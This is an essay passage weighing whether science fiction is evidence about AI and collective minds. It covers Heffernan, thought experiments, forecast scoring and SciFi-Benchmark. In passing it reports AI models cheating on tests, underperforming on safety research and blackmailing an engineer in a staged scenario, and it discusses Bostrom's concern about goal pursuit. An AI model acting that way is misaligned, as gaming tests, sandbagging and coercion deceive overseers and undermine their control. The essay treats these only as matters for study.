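The literary scholar Teresa Heffernan uses a similar complaint about fiction against people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. In *Orga is not Mecha* (2023), she argues that the fear of superintelligent machines itself came from reading fiction too literally.

Heffernan's main evidence concerns two mathematicians who worked together at Bletchley Park. In 1951 Alan Turing wrote that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip humans, and that people should expect them to take control as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon* (1872). In that novel, the Erewhonians fear that their machines are evolving and destroy everything invented in the previous 271 years. Butler said he was joking, and that applying Darwin's theory to machines was a "specious misuse of analogy". Heffernan thinks Turing missed the joke. In the 1960s I. J. Good wrote that outside science fiction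 people seldom discussed keeping such machines under control, and that it was sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously.

Heffernan then describes how fiction and AI research have influenced each other. Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky while making *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and their predictions helped shape the film's computer, HAL 9000. Researchers have since asked whether they could build a machine that matches HAL. She also offers a psychological explanation: people in the AI industry blame imaginary rogue machines for harm to avoid facing the environmental and social harm their industry does.

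Her best point is that the evidence is circular. The film was partly based on the opinions of experts in 1968, so it isn't independent support for what they were saying, though a viewer might take it that way.

The rest of the argument is weaker. Turing and Good read science fiction and thought it relevant, but they also gave reasons for their views. Turing argued that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Good argued that machines could design better machines, an argument Vinge later used in his forecast. These arguments may be wrong, but their authors' interest in science fiction does not refute them. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its own tail, and he was right about the structure. The psychological explanation has a similar weakness, because people can fear something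 for bad reasons and still be right that it is dangerous.

Heffernan also writes that in AI "fiction often stands in place of any proof". That claim is harder to defend now that researchers have watched real models cheat on tests and do worse work on safety research. Some of this evidence does begin with a made-up scenario, such as Anthropic's test in which a model can blackmail an engineer. But Anthropic didn't decide what the model would do, as Kubrick did with HAL. The result is an observation of how the model behaves in that kind of scenario, though the model might have recognised a familiar plot and continued it.

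Yudkowsky and Heffernan therefore agree about method but disagree about superintelligence. Both can be consistent, because excluding *The Terminator* from the debate removes a bad reason to expect a robot war and an equally bad reason to expect humans to win it, but leaves the other arguments in place.

### How philosophers get away with inventing things

Philosophers also reason from events that never happened. They ask whether a driver should divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, or whether anyone would choose to live in a machine that supplied perfect happiness. Anyone who rejects a story as evidence only because it is invented would have to reject these thought experiments too.

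De Smedt and De Cruz (2015) argue in *The epistemic value of speculative fiction* that thought experiments and science fiction rely on the same mental abilities, mainly imagining the future and how things might have been otherwise. For example, Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964) and a 2003 paper by Bostrom both suggest that people who can simulate minds may well be living in a simulation themselves. Galouye also asks what the creators of a simulation owe to the people inside it, which Bostrom's paper leaves aside.

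De Smedt and De Cruz count detail as a merit of fiction, and they compare a philosopher's trolley case with "33", an episode of *Battlestar Galactica*. The trolley case has almost no detail, so readers feel little about anyone in it. In "33", the leaders of the last human survivors destroy one of their own ships, which may have 1,345 people aboard, because they suspect it is leading the enemy to the fleet. Viewers see how the leaders suffer for the decision. De Smedt and De Cruz add that even experts don't judge short cases consistently. When Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers several trolley cases, the order of the cases affected whether the philosophers judged them morally equivalent.

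An invented story used as a thought experiment can refute a claim about every possible case, because one coherent counterexample is enough. Schwitzgebel and Nelson can use something like Leckie's ship to ask whether every system must contain a whole number of minds, even though nobody has built one. Their conclusion rests on premises that they state and that a critic can reject. A prediction that a warship with human bodies would probably turn against its ruler, because Leckie's does, would not have such premises to support it.

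Thought experiments are more vulnerable to the other complaints. Philosophers choose cases that produce a strong reaction, and the trolley study shows how much that reaction can depend on what people have just read.

Long stories also have a weakness that short cases avoid, which is that the author decides how everything turns out. De Smedt and De Cruz say that destroying the ship was right because the pursuit then stops and 47,973 people survive, but the pursuit stops because the writers chose that outcome. They also praise Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966) for showing in detail how a society without laws could function. His lunar colonists descend from convicts who all started with nothing, so old injustices hardly trouble them, and families and friends reliably deal with murderers. The novel is more useful for showing what Heinlein had to assume to make such a society work.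 *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* would benefit from a similar novel that showed readers what must be assumed at each step towards merging.

### Choosing possibilities and predicting them

An author's taste for drama matters less if readers use stories only as a source of possibilities. People have to think of a possibility before they can judge how likely it is, and an exciting idea can still be true. Stories also supply distinctions, which have no probability. For example, the difference between a hive that obeys a queen and one that nobody commands is clear whether or not either exists.

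Yudkowsky answers that most of the effort goes into finding the right possibility. There are countless possible futures, and a detailed plot picks one with almost no evidence for singling it out. If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, finding the right one takes 10 bits of information, and a story gives an answer without that information. This is a strong objection to starting from a single famous film, but a weaker one to reading many stories that contradict each other, because someone who knows the Tines and the geth as well as the Borg is less likely to assume that a collective has to be like any of them.

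*Evolution of the Science Fiction Writer's Capacity to Imagine the Future* (2018) credits science fiction writers with "often uncanny powers" to envision technologies before they exist. The writers themselves are usually more modest. According to Big Issue, Asimov disclaimed any gift of prophecy and liked to mention his story "Everest", which predicted that nobody would ever climb the mountain. The story was published seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the top.

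Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research made the most systematic check of science fiction writers' forecasts. They collected about a third of the non-fiction by Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, extracted every prediction about technology they could find, and judged whether each had come true. Leech (2022) concluded in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work and was then co-head of the funder Open Philanthropy, reports the results for predictions at least thirty years ahead. The percentages leave out predictions too ambiguous to score. "Difficult" predictions are those that went well beyond the trends of their time.

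| Author | Right | Wrong | Share right | Difficult predictions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 44% | 10 of 21 |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 47% | 14 of 24 |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 32% | 1 of 17 |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on their telephone screens, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Heinlein predicted in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that it probably would not.

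Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, finds Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad. There is no agreed standard for judging such records, since a person could score 100 per cent by predicting only that the sun will rise. Scoring is also partly subjective. Spicer, in *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, had an AI model rescore predictions from one of Asimov's newspaper articles, and it agreed with Arb's scores on 7 of the 10 predictions that both had identified. Judges can disagree far more. Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur, credited the futurist Ray Kurzweil with 86 per cent accuracy on a list of predictions that Luu scored at 7 per cent. Luu gave two other well-known futurists 3 and 10 per cent, and found that the better forecasters knew their subjects deeply instead of applying one big idea to everything.

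Arb deliberately left fiction out, so none of the predictions in the table came from a story. Nobody seems to have made a comparable count of forecasts inside novels, which would be difficult because it is rarely clear from a novel which of its inventions the author expects to see. The record therefore suggests that the opinions of some science fiction writers deserve a little weight, as those of other thoughtful people do, but it gives no reason to extend that weight to their plots.

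### Testing what a story suggests

People who know a story too well can still test its idea in an experiment whose result they do not control. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan and colleagues propose doing this by turning science fiction's thought experiments into behavioural experiments. Their reason is that people can change a technology's course while it is new, but by the time they know what it will do, it is hard to change.

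Researchers vary one feature of a simulated technology at a time and record what volunteers do. The simulation may be a written description, a mock phone app, virtual reality or a robot controlled by a hidden person. In a line of research that began about a decade ago, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with software agents. They cooperated less with a cooperative machine than with another person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine.

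Rahwan and colleagues list three ways in which such an experiment can mislead. Volunteers may be bad at behaving like people of the future. The technology may turn out differently, as it did after surveys twenty years ago about using nanotechnology to improve people's minds. Society may also change, as when the COVID-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept robots as carers. They therefore advise studying technologies that exist at least as small prototypes and have moderate effects that appear quickly. A team of AI agents that appears to its human manager as a single colleague would meet these criteria, while a planet-wide hive mind meets none of them.

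Yudkowsky's worry about familiar stories also applies here, because volunteers who get only a brief description of a technology may fill in the rest from science fiction they know. Rahwan and colleagues suggest giving them as much context as possible. But an experiment can only correct answers to the question the researcher thought to ask, and the researcher may have got that question from a film.

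Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025), in *SciFi-Benchmark*, test AI models instead of people. They had Google's Gemini list 824 works in which a machine makes an important decision, recall each decision, and write a question about it with good and bad alternatives to what the machine did. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. Three people then judged 264 of the answers, from 51 questions about six works. The main results use the 189 answers on which all three agreed.

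The fictional machines' decisions matched the human judgments 21.2 per cent of the time, while Gemini's own judgments did so 79.4 per cent of the time. Guessing would have scored about 52 per cent. When the researchers gave Gemini a *constitution*, meaning a written list of rules, the best result rose to 95.8 per cent. That constitution was a revised version of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, though several that Gemini had drawn from the stories did almost as well. Gemini's task was also easier with a constitution, because it had to say whether an answer broke a rule rather than whether the answer was desirable.

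The 21.2 per cent is best understood as a measurement of plots, because writers need their machines to do something wrong to have a story. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that fiction may favour interesting dangers over mundane ones. This bias also affected the rules derived from the stories. One rule that Gemini derived from the play *R.U.R.* forbade violence against humans except in self-defence, a loophole that a later automatic revision closed. Gemini's recall of the stories was also unreliable. In its version of *The Terminator*, Skynet attacks humanity to protect life on the planet rather than to protect itself.

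Sermanet and colleagues conclude that a powerful AI is unlikely to turn the world into paperclips through a trivial misunderstanding of its instructions. The paperclip example comes from Bostrom's philosophy, not from a novel. Their experiment can't support this conclusion, because it shows that a model can recognise which actions people would want, while Bostrom's concern is that a machine could understand what people want and still pursue something else. The models that cheated in OpenAI's and AISI's tests presumably knew that cheating was wrong.

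Rules drawn from the stories were also among the best on a separate test, which consists mostly of situations from real photographs and hospital injury reports. This suggests that fiction can be a source of useful rules, but the evidence that they are useful comes from the test rather than the stories.

### What a hive-mind story can support

Whether a story is evidence depends on the claim. A reader of a novel about a hive mind might conclude that such a mind is conceivable, physically possible, likely, or desirable.

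| Claim about a hive mind | What a story can contribute | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|
| It is conceivable | A description detailed enough to examine | A check for hidden contradictions |
| It is physically possible | A mechanism to check | Physics, biology or engineering |
| It is likely | The author's opinion, at most | Observations, experiments and forecasts with a record |
| It is desirable | A sense of what people might gain or miss | Moral argument, and evidence about the real consequences |

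Fiction provides its strongest evidence about what is conceivable. Even this evidence is not conclusive, because a skilled writer can make a contradiction easy to overlook, as many time-travel plots do.

A story is evidence that something is physically possible only as far as a reader can check it. A calculation using the speed of sound doesn't rule out Vinge's Tines, but Stapledon's telepathic galaxy gives a physicist nothing to calculate. Stories are weakest as evidence of how likely something is, though people in the AI debate most often want to use them for that.

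The hardest question to judge from fiction is whether a collective mind would be desirable. Viewers of *Pluribus* may discover that they care about being able to disagree, or that they would give it up for an end to war, which an argument might not have shown them. The evidence is their own reaction, which is real even though the Others are fictional. But Gilligan chose to make the Others face starvation, so a viewer who rejects hive minds for that reason has learned about the plot rather than about their own values.

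### Would a collective AI have a single point of failure?

Someone who watches the Borg Queen die in *First Contact* might conclude that a collective AI would have a single point of failure, one part whose loss stops the whole.

The film shows that a collective mind could conceivably fail when it loses its center, but the early Borg, who keep going with most of their ship disabled, show that one could conceivably survive such damage too. Engineers already know that both are physically possible, because some computer networks fail when their central server does and others were built to survive the loss of any one machine.

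The film provides almost no support for the claim that a collective AI *would* be like this. Its makers needed an ending, and a queen would have provided one whatever real collectives are like, so the ratio in the formula is close to 1. The claim also requires that the AI has a hub, that the other parts can't work without it, that there is no spare, that an opponent can reach it, and that nobody can repair it in time. If these conditions were independent and each were 80 per cent likely, the chance of all five being true would be about a third. The real figures depend on the system's design. Patel's imagined firm has a hub, but today's chatbots do not have to depend on a single data centre.

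Other stories help show that the claim is ambiguous, because their collective minds fail in two different ways. The formics fail when they lose their queens, whereas the early Borg fail because one command works on every drone. Copies of an AI are more exposed to the second kind of failure, though the reason to worry about it comes from experiments rather than fiction, as the spread of cheating among Vaid's agents suggests.

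A single point of failure would give people an off switch, but it would also give a thief or a saboteur one thing to attack. Audiences cheer when the Queen dies because they side with the people trying to stop her, but they might feel differently about a collective that ran their hospitals.

Engineers can test much of this directly in any particular system. For example, they could switch off the coordinator of a team of AI agents halfway through one job, give every agent the same misleading instruction in another run, and compare how much of the work still gets done.
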